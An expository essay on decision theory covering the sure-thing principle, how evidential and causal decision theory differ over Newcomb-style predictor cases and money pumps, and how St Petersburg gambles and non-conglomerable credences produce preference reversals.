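Mary's preferences obey the updating condition. Whether she supposes that box A is full or that it is empty, she already prefers taking both boxes. She violates the sure-thing principle, at least as the story of the businessman suggests it, but nobody can accept the principle in that unrestricted form.

A student is deciding whether to study for an exam. She values passing at 100 and the effort of studying at −10. She has a 90 percent chance of passing if she studies and a 30 percent chance if she doesn't.

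| | Passes | Fails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies | 90 | −10 | 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 10 = 80 |
| Does not study | 100 | 0 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 |

Whether she is going to pass or fail, she would be better off by 10 if she hadn't studied. But studying is better by 50 in expectation, because it makes her more likely to pass. Case-by-case reasoning leaves this out, since it compares the two acts only with the result held fixed. The averaging argument for the sure-thing principle needs the same weights for both acts, but here the weights on passing and failing are 0.9 and 0.1 if she studies and 0.3 and 0.7 if she doesn't.

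Arntzenius gives a betting example of the same mistake. Harry is 90 percent confident that the Yankees will beat the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. If he divides the possibilities into "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet", the Red Sox bet is better by $1 in both cases. But it loses 70 cents on average, whereas the Yankees bet gains 70 cents. Arntzenius attributes the problem to a correlation between the acts and the cases. He then has to make an exception for Newcomb's problem, where the contents of the box are also correlated with the acts. A causal test needs no exception, because Harry's choice of bet influences whether he wins it, but Mary's choice does not influence what is in the box.

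The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, changed Savage's story to make the same point. Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, retells his version. The election is now for mayor, and the businessman thinks that buying the property would help the Democrat win. Suppose he also thinks that the Democrat would be a disaster for the city. Buying could then be a good deal once either candidate has won and a terrible one beforehand. Jeffrey restricted the principle to cases in which the states are independent of the acts. For a follower of EDT, this means that an event must be equally probable given either act:

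$$Cr(E \mid f) = Cr(E \mid g).$$

Pearl considers this too restrictive. He requires only that the act not *influence* the event, which he writes as

$$P(E \mid do(f)) = P(E \mid do(g)).$$

Here *do(f)* means that someone brings f about rather than observes it. The invented figures below, for 200 patients, show the difference. Severely ill patients are more likely to seek treatment.

| Recovered | Mild illness | Severe illness | All |
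|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 18 of 20 (90%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 42 of 100 |
| Untreated | 64 of 80 (80%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 68 of 100 |

Treated patients do better in each severity group but worse overall, a pattern known as Simpson's paradox. A doctor should still treat the next patient, because the treatment helps in both groups and giving it doesn't change how ill the patient was to begin with. Pearl's condition holds, so the doctor can reason case by case. In the data, however, treatment and severity are not independent, and Pearl thinks Jeffrey's restriction would exclude such examples. Jeffrey could answer that independence should hold in the doctor's own credences. If she alone decides who gets the treatment, she need not take her decision as a sign of how ill the patient is.

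The same figures give a version of a game that the statistician Colin Blyth published in 1972 as a counterexample to Savage's principle. You draw patients' files at random until you find a treated patient, or until you find an untreated one, and then bet that this patient recovered. If you learn how ill the patient was, a treated patient is the better bet, whether the illness was mild or severe. But before you draw, an untreated patient is the better bet, with a 68 percent chance of having recovered, compared with 42 percent for a treated one. Pearl's condition excludes this case because your choice of search influences whether you end up with a mildly or severely ill patient.

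Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, also uses a causal restriction but stays closer to P2. Suppose that your choice does not causally influence whether E is true, and that f and g are equally rational on the supposition that E is false. Then f is at least as rational as g if and only if it is at least as rational on the supposition that E is true. A weaker version applies only when f and g lead to exactly the same outcome whenever E is false.

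Mary's preferences can violate even the weaker version. Suppose the game-master has removed the dollar from box B if box A is empty. She then gets nothing from either choice when A is empty, and $1 more from taking both when A is full. Since she can't influence whether A is full, Gallow's principle ranks taking both higher. EDT still values taking only A at 9 and taking both at 0.1 × 11 = 1.1.

| Case | Does the act influence the event? | Is the act evidence about the event? | Jeffrey's version applies | Pearl's and Gallow's restriction is met |
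|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savage's presidential election | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The student's exam | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mary's boxes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

EDT satisfies Jeffrey's version because the weights are equal whenever it applies. So the two sides can agree about the businessman and the student and still disagree about whether Mary has violated the sure-thing principle. A causalist can't settle Newcomb's problem just by noting that taking both boxes is better in each case, since an evidentialist will deny that the cases are independent in the relevant sense. Similarly, in Wells's coin toss, Jeffrey's restriction explains how an evidentialist can coherently buy the box after seeing the light, but it doesn't make it easier to believe that she should pay $3,000 for something she could have for free.

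## The buyer who pays to stop herself: sequences of choices against causal decision theory

A follower of CDT may pay today to prevent a choice that she will make tomorrow, even if she learns nothing in between. This can happen even though she seems better placed than Mary, since her beliefs obey Reflection, her causal values obey Desire Reflection, and she respects the sure-thing principle in Gallow's causal form. The reason is that under CDT she ignores what an act reveals about the past when she is choosing it, but takes it into account when she is only predicting it.

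### Two boxes for a dollar each

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer can buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted her choice and put $3 in each box he thought she would leave. The buyer and seller both think his prediction has a 75 percent chance of being right.

Whichever box she buys, it contains the $3 only if he was wrong. A purchase is therefore worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 on average, so a follower of EDT buys nothing.

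A follower of CDT holds the contents fixed. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be her credences that the seller predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2, before she takes her own choice into account. Box 1 contains the money unless he predicted that she would buy it, so her credence that it does is p₀ + p₂. For box 2 it is p₀ + p₁. The three credences add up to 1, so

$$(p_0 + p_2) + (p_0 + p_1) = 1 + p_0 \geq 1.$$

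At least one of the boxes must therefore have at least a 50% chance of containing the money. By her standard, buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so she buys it. As soon as she does, she agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

This loss is only an average, and followers of EDT and CDT disagree about how to calculate averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore look for a guaranteed loss. They add an extra offer before the sale, because a buyer who foresaw that she would pay a small fee to return the box afterwards might not buy it. The seller makes his prediction on Sunday, and the buyer will choose on Tuesday. On Monday he offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. He hasn't tried to predict her answer to this offer, and she cannot commit on Monday to refusing the boxes on Tuesday.

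Since she can't make Tuesday's choice on Monday, she predicts it as she would predict anything else. She knows that she will buy a box and lose 25 cents on average. Cancelling costs 20 cents, so she accepts that certain loss, although she could have refused every offer and lost nothing. The fault seems to lie in Tuesday's choice, because someone who followed EDT on Monday but expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would pay too.

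Like the sophisticated Rhoda, the buyer pays to stop her later self. But Rhoda changes her mind only after hearing about her ticket, and Mary only after seeing what is in the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a follower of CDT also changes her mind in Newcomb's problem. Before the predictor examines her, she would pay to commit to taking one box, and afterwards she takes both. She can explain the change, because committing can influence the prediction only before the examination, but nothing comparable happens to the buyer between Monday and Tuesday.

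Even the values she puts on the boxes may stay the same. Suppose she is equally likely to buy either box, and the seller, when wrong, always predicts the other one. Each box then has an even chance of containing the money. By CDT's standard, buying box 1 and buying box 2 are each worth 50 cents on both days, as Desire Reflection requires. But on Monday she values buying *whichever box she will in fact choose* at minus 25 cents.

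### Making the choice hard to predict

The seller needs very little skill at prediction, which weakens a causalist's possible reply that no seller could predict her well enough. She will buy one of two boxes, so he would be right half the time by guessing. If he is right 55 percent of the time, he can put $2.10 in a box instead of $3. She will still value one of the boxes at least 5 cents above its price, and he will make 5.5 cents on average. People are often more predictable than that. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a program that had reportedly won 61 percent more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against people. If the buyer were a deterministic computer program and the seller had its source code, he could predict it perfectly.

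She could protect herself by tossing a coin whose result he can't foresee. The box she bought would then have an even chance of containing $3, and she would gain 50 cents on average. But ordinary CDT gives her no reason to prefer tossing it. A toss is worth the average of the two boxes, so it can't be worth more than the better box. If she thinks the boxes are equally good, she may toss a coin, but she may also take the first in alphabetical order, and then the seller can exploit her.

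The seller can also empty both boxes if he sees her use the coin. Her toss would then *cause* her to lose the money, so under CDT she would rather choose without it. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to think observing a coin toss is less realistic than predicting a choice. The coin therefore protects a buyer only if she is disposed to use it and the seller can't respond to her using it.

### Deliberating until beliefs settle

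Perhaps the buyer chooses too early. As she becomes more confident that she will buy a particular box, she gets evidence that the box is empty. The next table keeps the assumptions that she is sure to buy one of the boxes and that the seller, when mistaken, always names the other.

| Credence that she will buy box 1 | Value of buying box 1 | Value of buying box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.25 | −$0.25 |
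| 25% | $0.88 | $0.13 |
| 50% | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 100% | −$0.25 | $1.25 |

Philosophers call this *decision instability*. If she leans towards box 1, box 2 looks better, and vice versa. She reaches an equilibrium only when she is equally likely to buy either box, because the two then look equally good.

Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, defends CDT against similar cases by the philosopher Andy Egan. Joyce argues that the people in Egan's cases make binding choices before they have processed all their information about what their acts would cause. He thinks a person should take all of that information into account before maximizing causal expected utility. Arntzenius modified CDT in a similar way, but Joyce, unlike Arntzenius, thinks a person can rationally choose something she knows she will regret.

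This kind of deliberation doesn't save the buyer's money. At the equilibrium, each box seems worth 50 cents more than it costs and declining is worth nothing, so she still buys one. If the seller can predict which, she still loses 25 cents on average, and on Monday she still has reason to pay to stop herself. Joyce's view explains why she may buy a box despite the regret she foresees, but it doesn't remove the certain loss.

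In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz defends a stricter version of CDT, which permits an act only if it still looks best once the person has chosen it. None of the buyer's options meets this condition. If she chooses one box, the other looks better, and if she chooses to buy nothing, both boxes are probably full, so buying one looks better. Schwarz concludes that she should remain undecided, and that something other than a rational choice, perhaps an unconscious process, will then determine what she does.

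If the seller can't foresee how her indecision will end, it works like the coin. She gains 50 cents on average, so she shouldn't pay on Monday, and she does better than a follower of EDT. If the seller can foresee it, even indecision is no longer stable. Schwarz thinks that buying nothing would still be better than buying a box, so she again has no reason to pay. Schwarz also considers the view that no option is permitted or forbidden in this case. On that view she should pay if she expects to buy a box, but CDT would not have permitted the purchase.

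Schwarz's version deals well with an unpredictable buyer. It is less convincing for a predictable one, because it relies on the intuition that she should buy nothing. CDT does not explain this intuition, since a buyer about to decline would think that each box probably contained $3.

### Newcomb Insurance

In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), the philosopher Arif Ahmed raised a related problem, which Schwarz examines in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*. A player takes either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and an empty transparent one. A nearly infallible predictor has put $100 in the opaque box if she predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the player would take both. Before anyone opens the opaque box, the player must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on "wrong" wins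 $75 or loses $25.

| The player's two choices | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bets "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bets "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bets "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bets "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

Suppose the player is sophisticated and considers the bet first. Whether she has taken one box or both by then, she will be almost certain that the predictor foresaw it, so she will bet on "right". Given that bet, if she thinks the opaque box is full, she expects to win $125 by taking one box and $25 by taking both. If she thinks it is empty, she expects to lose $75 by taking one box and to win $25 by taking both. CDT can therefore lead her to either of the two pairs of choices that end with a bet on "right", depending on how likely she thinks it is that the box is full.

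Both pairs of choices that include betting on "right" are dominated. Whatever the predictor expected, taking both boxes and betting on "wrong" pays $50 more than taking one and betting on "right", and taking one box and betting on "wrong" pays $50 more than taking both and betting on "right".

Ahmed uses this against the simplest argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's original problem, which is that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that some particular alternative would pay more. He thinks that whatever supports this rule for single acts also supports it for sequences. If a causalist can ignore the rule for sequences, then it loses its support for single acts too.

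Schwarz replies that the rule for single acts is to make the most of what you can control. When the player chooses her boxes, she doesn't control the later bet. If she took both boxes hoping for $175, she would still bet on "right" later and get $25. Schwarz compares her to someone in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two people does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. Neither person can bring about the better outcome alone, as with Buchak's two Rhodas.

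He also denies that the player violates preference reflection, although she seems to favour a bet on "wrong" in advance and a bet on "right" later. If she expects to take one box, she already thinks in advance that a bet on "wrong" would cost her money. She prefers the *pair* of taking both boxes and betting on "wrong". She still prefers that pair when she makes her bet, but by then she can't bring it about.

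Choosing a dominated pair of options also hurts the player less than one might think. If she takes one box and bets on "right", she almost always wins $125, whereas players who aim for $175 almost always lose $25. The other dominated pair is harder to defend, because it pays $25 when she could have had $75 for certain. Schwarz's preferred version of CDT rules that pair out, because if several options would each look best once chosen, it requires her to choose the one that is then worth most. She therefore takes one box and bets on "right".

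### A plan that nobody can carry out

Even so, a player who follows this best-equilibrium version of CDT sometimes can't carry out the only plan she could rationally choose. Schwarz shows this in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* by adding a coin to Ahmed's game. The player can now toss a fair coin to decide whether she takes one box or both. The predictor can foresee that she will toss it but not how it will land.

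First suppose that she can settle both choices at once. None of the four pairs in the table is stable. If she chooses to take one box and bet on "right", for example, she can be confident that the opaque box is full, but then taking both boxes and betting on "wrong" would pay more. The only stable plan is to toss the coin and bet on "wrong". If the opaque box is full, this plan pays $75 or $175, which averages $125. If it is empty, the plan pays $75 or −$25, which averages $25. Since the predictor can only guess the result of the toss, both cases are equally likely and the plan is worth $75.

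Now suppose she makes the choices one at a time. She knows that if she takes one box, she will bet on "right" and get $125, which is more than the $75 she expects from the coin. Taking one box is also stable in this case, because the tempting alternative requires a different bet, and she doesn't yet control the bet. So the best-equilibrium version rules out tossing the coin, and she can't carry out the plan.

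She is $50 better off on average as a result. She should not bind herself to a complete plan, even if she could. Schwarz's explanation is that controlling both choices would let her do at least as well whatever the box contains, but would also be evidence that it contains less, because the predictor knows that such a player can't settle on taking one box. He argues that, in all but some unusual cases, the best-equilibrium version blocks a rational plan only when the power to choose plans would be bad news in this way.

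A more permissive version of CDT lets the player choose any stable option. She may then toss the coin and bet on "wrong" as planned, unless she gets unexpected news about the prediction. But she may also take both boxes and bet on "right", which pays $25.

In another of Schwarz's examples, a player who follows the best-equilibrium version begins her plan and then abandons it. She can press one button now and another later. If an infallible predictor foresaw that she would press only the first, she gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 otherwise. If the predictor foresaw anything else, she gets $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise. Pressing both is the only stable plan. Pressing only the first is unstable because, if the predictor foresaw it, she would get $3 more by pressing neither. Once she has pressed the first button, however, that option is gone, so she can leave the second button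 alone, confident that the predictor foresaw this, and collect $12 instead of $10.

In these examples the player gives up her plan and gains money. They are evidence against the idea that a rational person's plans and later choices must always agree, but they don't justify the buyer's choice to pay 20 cents for nothing.

### A tragedy of the commons within one person

The defences based on deliberation rely on some instability in the later choice. Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* describes a loss that doesn't depend on this instability. It involves three boxes, A, B and C, whose contents depend on which box a predictor expected you to end up with.

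| Predicted final box | In A | In B | In C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | $100 | −$100 |
| B | −$100 | 0 | $100 |
| C | $100 | −$100 | 0 |

If an amount is negative, you must pay it. The prediction is right 80 percent of the time, and each of the other two boxes is the predicted one 10 percent of the time. You choose a box and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one in the order A, B, C, A.

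Suppose you have chosen A. If you expect to keep it, A is worth 0 on average and B is worth 0.8 × $100 − 0.1 × $100 = $70. If you expect to exchange it, A is worth −$70 and B is worth 0. Either way, B is worth $70 more, so CDT requires you to pay the $60. The same happens if you begin with B or C. You end up paying $60 for a box that is worth nothing on average and that you could have chosen for free. A follower of EDT keeps her first box and breaks even on average.

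More deliberation doesn't help, since the exchange looks better whatever you expect to do. Gallow also doubts that the causalist can blame the predictor here, as she does in Newcomb's problem, for offering some people more money. Someone indifferent between any two boxes would refuse to pay for the exchange and do better in the same environment.

Gallow nevertheless accepts that paying is rational. He compares your earlier and later selves to people who share a pasture and ruin it because each has good reason to graze more animals. If you can't bind your future self, a series of rational choices can lead to a foreseeable loss, which he calls an intrapersonal tragedy of the commons. He adds that followers of EDT lose money in other sequences, such as Wells's. But a causalist who defends the payment this way can't also use Wells's sequence to refute EDT. Gallow says that admirers of diachronic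 Dutch books will have to state them more carefully.

Schwarz agrees that a person's temporal parts are like separate agents, but he objects to the comparison with the tragedy of the commons. People ruin a common pasture because each cares more about their own animals than about the others'. They wouldn't ruin it if everyone cared only about the total. Your earlier and later selves in Gallow's problem care about the same total, and so do the buyer's Monday and Tuesday selves.

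Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate the difficulty with a case in which the buyer's spouse answers the Monday offer. The couple share a bank account, have the same beliefs and both follow CDT. The spouse still pays 20 cents to prevent the purchase, because the spouse treats the purchase as evidence that the box is empty, while the buyer sets that evidence aside when choosing. Two people with the same aims and information therefore value the same purchase differently. In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed (2018) blames this difference for CDT's certain losses. He denies that people have a special perspective on their own acts that hides connections an observer can see or makes them irrelevant.

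Schwarz instead compares Gallow's case to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor never makes a mistake and foresees that two people will choose A first. A contains nothing for the one who follows EDT and will keep it, but a bill for $100 for the one who follows CDT and will exchange it. In this sense the arrangement favours followers of EDT. Schwarz concedes, however, that followers of CDT don't have worse options when they first choose. They could take the box they will end up with and keep the $60 if they could trust themselves not to exchange it.

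### Planning ahead or expecting the worst

Since the buyer would do better if she could commit herself, one could change CDT so that on Tuesday she follows the policy she would have chosen on Monday. She would then no longer pay to cancel, because buying nothing is always 20 cents better. This is a causalist form of resolute choice, and it has a similar difficulty with choices that no longer matter.

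Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine someone who decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint. A predictor examines her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. On Thursday she would have committed to taking one box, since the commitment could still influence the prediction. So under this rule she takes one box on Saturday, but only because she had a decision to make on Thursday. The rule also doesn't help a buyer who has no Monday offer, because she still buys a box and loses 25 cents on average.

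The worst-case rule from Ellsberg's urn works better in that single choice. Suppose the buyer has a set of probabilities for the boxes instead of exact credences, and box 1 is probably empty on one of them and box 2 on another. Each purchase then has an expected loss in the worst case, so she declines. She still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that pays more whatever the predictor has done. But this rule violates P2 and leads to reversals like the bettor's at Ellsberg's urn.

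### Why steady advice conflicts with the sure-thing principle

Gallow wants a theory whose advice doesn't change as a person makes up her mind. He thinks an option isn't really permitted if choosing it makes it impermissible. *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* proves that any such theory that meets two modest assumptions must give up the causal sure-thing principle.

Gallow calls a theory *stable* if it ranks all the options using only the value of each act in each state and the probability of each state given each act, where the states are things the act can't influence. The ranking can't depend on how likely you think you are to perform each act. EDT is stable, but ordinary CDT is not.

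- *Avoid Universal Uniform Domination*: an option is irrational if, compared with every other option, there is some amount such that it always pays less than that amount and the other option always pays more. This is much weaker than ordinary dominance, and followers of EDT accept it too.
- *Risk Neutrality*: suppose you don't care about risk. Replace the decision with one in which a predictor never makes a mistake and each option pays exactly what you would have expected it to pay, given the choice she predicted. The ranking of your options should stay the same.

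Two games make the proof easier to follow. In each, you must take one of two boxes, A or B. In the first game, whatever you choose, there is a 20 percent chance that A contains $1 and B nothing. Otherwise, a perfect predictor has put $1 in the box you will leave. In the second game, if the predictor expects you to take B, she puts $1 in A. If she expects you to take A, there is a 60 percent chance that she puts $1 in B and a 40 percent chance that she puts 50 cents in each box.

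| Expected contents in both games | If you take A | If you take B |
|---|---|---|
| Box A | $0.20 | $1 |
| Box B | $0.80 | 0 |

The expected contents are the same, so by Risk Neutrality a stable theory must rank the boxes the same way in both games. But the sure-thing principle requires it to rank them differently.

If the 20 percent chance comes up in the first game, A pays more for certain, so A is the better choice by the first assumption. If it doesn't come up, the boxes are symmetrical and must be equally good under any stable theory. A is therefore better overall by the sure-thing principle.

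In the second game, if each box contains 50 cents, it doesn't matter which you take, so by the sure-thing principle you can ignore this possibility. The rest of the game is symmetrical, so the boxes are equally good overall. On a theory that treats the two games alike, you can't prefer A in the first and be indifferent in the second.

A follower of EDT prefers A in both games. In the second, taking A is the only choice that could reveal 50 cents in the box, and she counts this in its favour although she can't influence it. One stable version of deliberation to equilibrium allows any act that has a positive probability at some equilibrium. In both games the equilibrium is where you are 62.5 percent confident that you will take A, so this version treats the boxes as equally good and violates the principle in the first game. Joyce's theory is not stable in Gallow's sense, because its advice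 can depend on how likely you initially think each act is. Gallow notes that it also violates the principle.

He proves a similar result for the weaker version of his principle, using the stronger assumption that removing an option uniformly dominated by every other option never makes a rational option irrational. Ordinary CDT violates this assumption. Suppose door X loses $100, door P wins $100, and door Q wins $101 only if an infallible predictor expected you to choose X. If you currently think you will choose X, the rational choice under CDT is Q. Without X on the menu, Q certainly contains nothing, so the rational choice under CDT is P.

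Causalists therefore have to choose between the sure-thing principle and stable advice. Giving up the principle isn't enough to prevent losses over time, since Gallow's own theory gives stable advice and still requires you to pay the $60.

### Whether other theories escape

Some philosophers doubt that this kind of problem can decide between CDT and EDT. In a talk called *Evidence, Causality, and Sequential Choice*, Gerard Rothfus responded to Ahmed with an example from Skyrms, arguing that evidentialists are hardly more consistent over time than causalists. The more general result in his 2024 paper of the same name depends on its two postulates and on the assumptions about belief that the critics of EDT and CDT use. One can therefore reject one of these, or accept that rational people are sometimes inconsistent over time.

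If Rothfus is right, inconsistency over time is not by itself a reason to prefer EDT. Their particular losses still need an explanation, because the two theories lose money in different cases. A follower of EDT keeps her 20 cents on Monday but pays $2,000 not to look at Wells's light, while a follower of CDT pays the 20 cents and looks at the light for free.

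## Two St Petersburg gambles: when infinitely many things might be learned

The troubles of EDT and CDT arise when a person's choice is evidence about something it can't influence. A person can also foresee that she will reverse her preference when nobody is predicting her, even if she forgets nothing, conditionalizes, and maximizes expected utility whenever an option has finitely many possible outcomes. This can happen whenever she might learn infinitely many different things and there is no limit to how much she can value an outcome.

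The standard example is the St Petersburg gamble. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The gamble pays $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds a dollar to the expected value:

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 2 + \tfrac14 \cdot 4 + \tfrac18 \cdot 8 + \dots = 1 + 1 + 1 + \dots$$

The expected value is therefore infinite, although every possible payoff is finite.

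In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) describe Lin, who values each extra dollar as much as the last, however many she has. If the gamble ended after n tosses and paid nothing when none of them landed heads, it would be worth exactly n dollars to her. The full gamble never pays less than this shortened version and might pay more, so it is worth more than n dollars, for every n. But she wouldn't exchange something worth more to her than any sum of money for the gamble, because the gamble is sure to pay a finite sum. So nothing she could have for certain is worth exactly as much as the gamble.

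### A circle of preferences

Suppose there are two such gambles, X and Y, with separate coins. If Lin learns that X paid $16, Y is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she would give up the $16 and another dollar for Y. She would do the same whatever X had paid. If she instead learned what Y had paid, she would give up that amount and another dollar for X, whatever the amount was.

The possible results of X form an infinite partition whose members one can list as first, second, third and so on. Russell and Isaacs's Countable Sure Thing Principle extends the sure-thing principle to such partitions. It leads to a contradiction in three steps.

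1. Given each possible result of X, Lin prefers Y minus $1 to X. By the countable principle, she prefers Y minus $1 to X outright.
2. Given each possible result of Y, she prefers X minus $1 to Y, so she prefers X minus $1 to Y outright.
3. By dominance, she prefers X to X minus $1 and Y to Y minus $1, because an extra dollar is better however the coins land.

If A ≻ B means that Lin prefers A to B, her preferences form a circle:

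$$Y \succ Y - \$1 \succ X \succ X - \$1 \succ Y.$$

Transitivity would then require Lin to prefer Y to itself. So if she values money without limit, she must give up the countable principle, transitivity or dominance. Dominance is the hardest to give up. Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, argues that we rank gambles in order to get better outcomes, so a ranking is useless if it doesn't place an option that is sure to turn out better higher than the alternative. If she gave up transitivity, Lin would have the circular preferences that money pumps exploit even in simple cases. Most of the debate is therefore about the countable principle.

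Chalmers's *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox* (2002) uses the two gambles to argue that the principle is false. The averaging argument for the finite principle doesn't apply here because the difference between Y's payoff and X's has no expected value. The case where X pays 2ⁱ dollars and Y pays 2ʲ dollars would contribute its probability times that difference, or 1/2ⁱ − 1/2ʲ, to the expected value.

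| | Y pays $2 | Y pays $4 | Y pays $8 | Y pays $16 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X pays $2 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 7/16 | … |
| X pays $4 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/8 | 3/16 | … |
| X pays $8 | −3/8 | −1/8 | 0 | 1/16 | … |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |

The entries in the first row approach 1/2, those in the second approach 1/4, and so on, so every row adds up to plus infinity. Likewise, every column adds up to minus infinity. Lin therefore wants Y if she learns what X paid, which picks out a row, and wants X if she learns what Y paid, which picks out a column. In a finite table, the row totals and the column totals would have the same sum, so the row totals could not all be positive while the column totals were all negative.

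### Paying not to look

Before Lin learns anything, X and Y give her the same chances of the same prizes, so suppose she is indifferent between them. She owns X. A dealer will tell her what X paid and then offer her Y in exchange for X and $100. She knows that she will accept, although she now thinks doing so would waste $100. Her preferences therefore violate preference reflection.

If she is naive, she listens, intending to keep X, and then makes the exchange. If she is sophisticated, she will pay $50 to avoid hearing the result, as Russell and Isaacs show with a similar story. But if she had listened and kept X, she would have been $50 richer however the coins landed. Rhoda would pay only a limited amount to avoid information, but the dealer can replace Lin's $100 with any sum, because every result of X is disappointing compared with Y.

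The better-informed friend Arntzenius imagined can't help Lin here. A friend who has seen X's result will tell her to take Y, and one who has seen Y's result will tell her to take X. Lin knows this in advance, but she can't follow both pieces of advice.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, give a version of the two-envelope paradox in which every calculation is finite by the time anyone makes a choice. It uses chances worked out in Broome's *The two-envelope paradox* (1995). Each of two lottery tickets pays some power of two in dollars. If one ticket pays $1, the other pays $2. If one pays more than $1, the other has a 3/7 chance of paying double that amount and a 4/7 chance of paying half. So someone who sees that one ticket pays $8 expects the other to pay 8/7 as much, or about $9.14.

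Two friends have agreed to share their winnings. One sees what the first St Petersburg ticket pays, and the other sees what the second pays. Each can then pay a cent to have the difference between the tickets applied to their account, as a gain if the unseen ticket pays more than the one they saw and as a loss if it pays less. Both expect to gain, so both pay. The two adjustments cancel, and together the friends lose two cents, even though they want the same thing and neither has miscalculated. Each ticket has an infinite expected value only for someone who hasn't yet seen what it pays.

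### A lottery over all the whole numbers

Beliefs can reverse in a similar way. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti defended the possibility of a lottery in which every whole number has an equal chance. A person's credence in each number must then be 0, since any positive credence, repeated often enough, would add up to more than 1. (One could use infinitesimal credences instead, but that wouldn't remove the problem.)

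These credences violate *countable additivity*. Under this rule, if no two claims on an infinite list can both be true, the credence that one of them is true equals the sum of the credences in each. Here the sum is 0, but she is certain that some number will win. The usual rule for "A or B" covers only finite lists. As Pawitan and Lee report, de Finetti objected that countable additivity would force him to favour some finite set of numbers, because nearly all of his credence would have to fall on one. Savage left it out of his postulates because he knew of no argument for it.

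Suppose there are two independent draws, M and N, and she learns that M is 1,000,000. Only a million numbers are less than or equal to M, and her credence that N is one of them is 0, so she becomes certain that N is larger. The same happens whatever M is. If she learned N instead, she would become certain that M was larger. Beforehand, she has no reason to favour either, so her credence that N is larger should be at most 1/2. If she knows that she is about to learn M, she knows that this credence will rise to 1.

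This violates even van Fraassen's span form of Reflection. She trusts her evidence and her response to it, so her case doesn't involve the drunken driver's self-doubt. She also couldn't satisfy Reflection by adjusting her present credence once and for all, because the credence it requires depends on which number someone is going to show her.

She lacks a property called *conglomerability*. Credences are conglomerable over a partition if the credence in each claim lies between the lowest and highest credences in that claim conditional on the partition's members. For someone who will learn which member is true and will conditionalize, this is the span form. All credences that obey the ordinary probability rules are conglomerable over finite partitions. If they are also countably additive, they are conglomerable over infinite partitions whose members one can list.

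Without countable additivity, a person can even choose what to believe. In an example from Arntzenius and colleagues, she begins with credence 1/2 that the winning number is odd. Suppose she asks which of the groups {1, 2, 4}, {3, 6, 8}, {5, 10, 12} and so on contains the winner. Each group has one odd number and two even ones, so her credence in an odd number will fall to 1/3 whatever the answer. If she asks instead about groups of five with one odd number in each, it will fall to 1/5.

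Countable additivity doesn't prevent every case. Suppose a dart lands at random on a square board, and a vertical strip covers a third of the board. Because there are as many lines as points, we can pair each vertical line in the strip with one point outside it, so that every outside point has exactly one partner. The pairs form a partition with too many members to list. If Gretel learns that the dart hit a particular line or the point paired with it, she will presumably think it much more likely to have hit the line. So her credence that the dart is in the strip is 1/3 now but will be higher whichever pair she learns about. If it will rise to 2/3, a bookmaker can take a dollar from her with one bet before the news and one after.

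One could reply that Gretel has no credences conditional on events of probability zero, such as the dart hitting a particular line or its partner. Arntzenius and colleagues find this unacceptable, because it leaves her with no guidance if she learns that such an event has happened.

### Putting a limit on value

Lin's credences already satisfy countable additivity, since the chances 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1. Her problem comes from her utilities. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli suggested that extra money matters less to people the more they have, and that utility might grow with the logarithm of the amount. On that assumption, the gamble is worth only $4, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*.

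But if the prizes grow faster, as in $4, $16, $256, $65,536 and so on, each the square of the last, their logarithms double each time and the expected utility is infinite again. Karl Menger argued in 1934 that only a utility function with an upper limit avoids this problem. *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010) replies that someone with logarithmic utility would never pay their whole fortune for a ticket, and so is less reckless than Menger thought. But if X and Y are both gambles of this faster-growing kind, anyone with logarithmic utility and more than a dollar to spare would still give up whatever X paid, plus a dollar, for Y.

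A limit on utility does solve the problem. Suppose the utility of x dollars is 1 − 1/x, which never reaches 1. The original St Petersburg gamble then has expected utility 2/3, the same as a certain $3. Lin would rather have Y if X pays $2, but would keep X if it pays $4 or more, so she no longer knows in advance which she will want. Whenever utility is bounded, adding up the table by rows or by columns gives the same total, and the countable principle holds.

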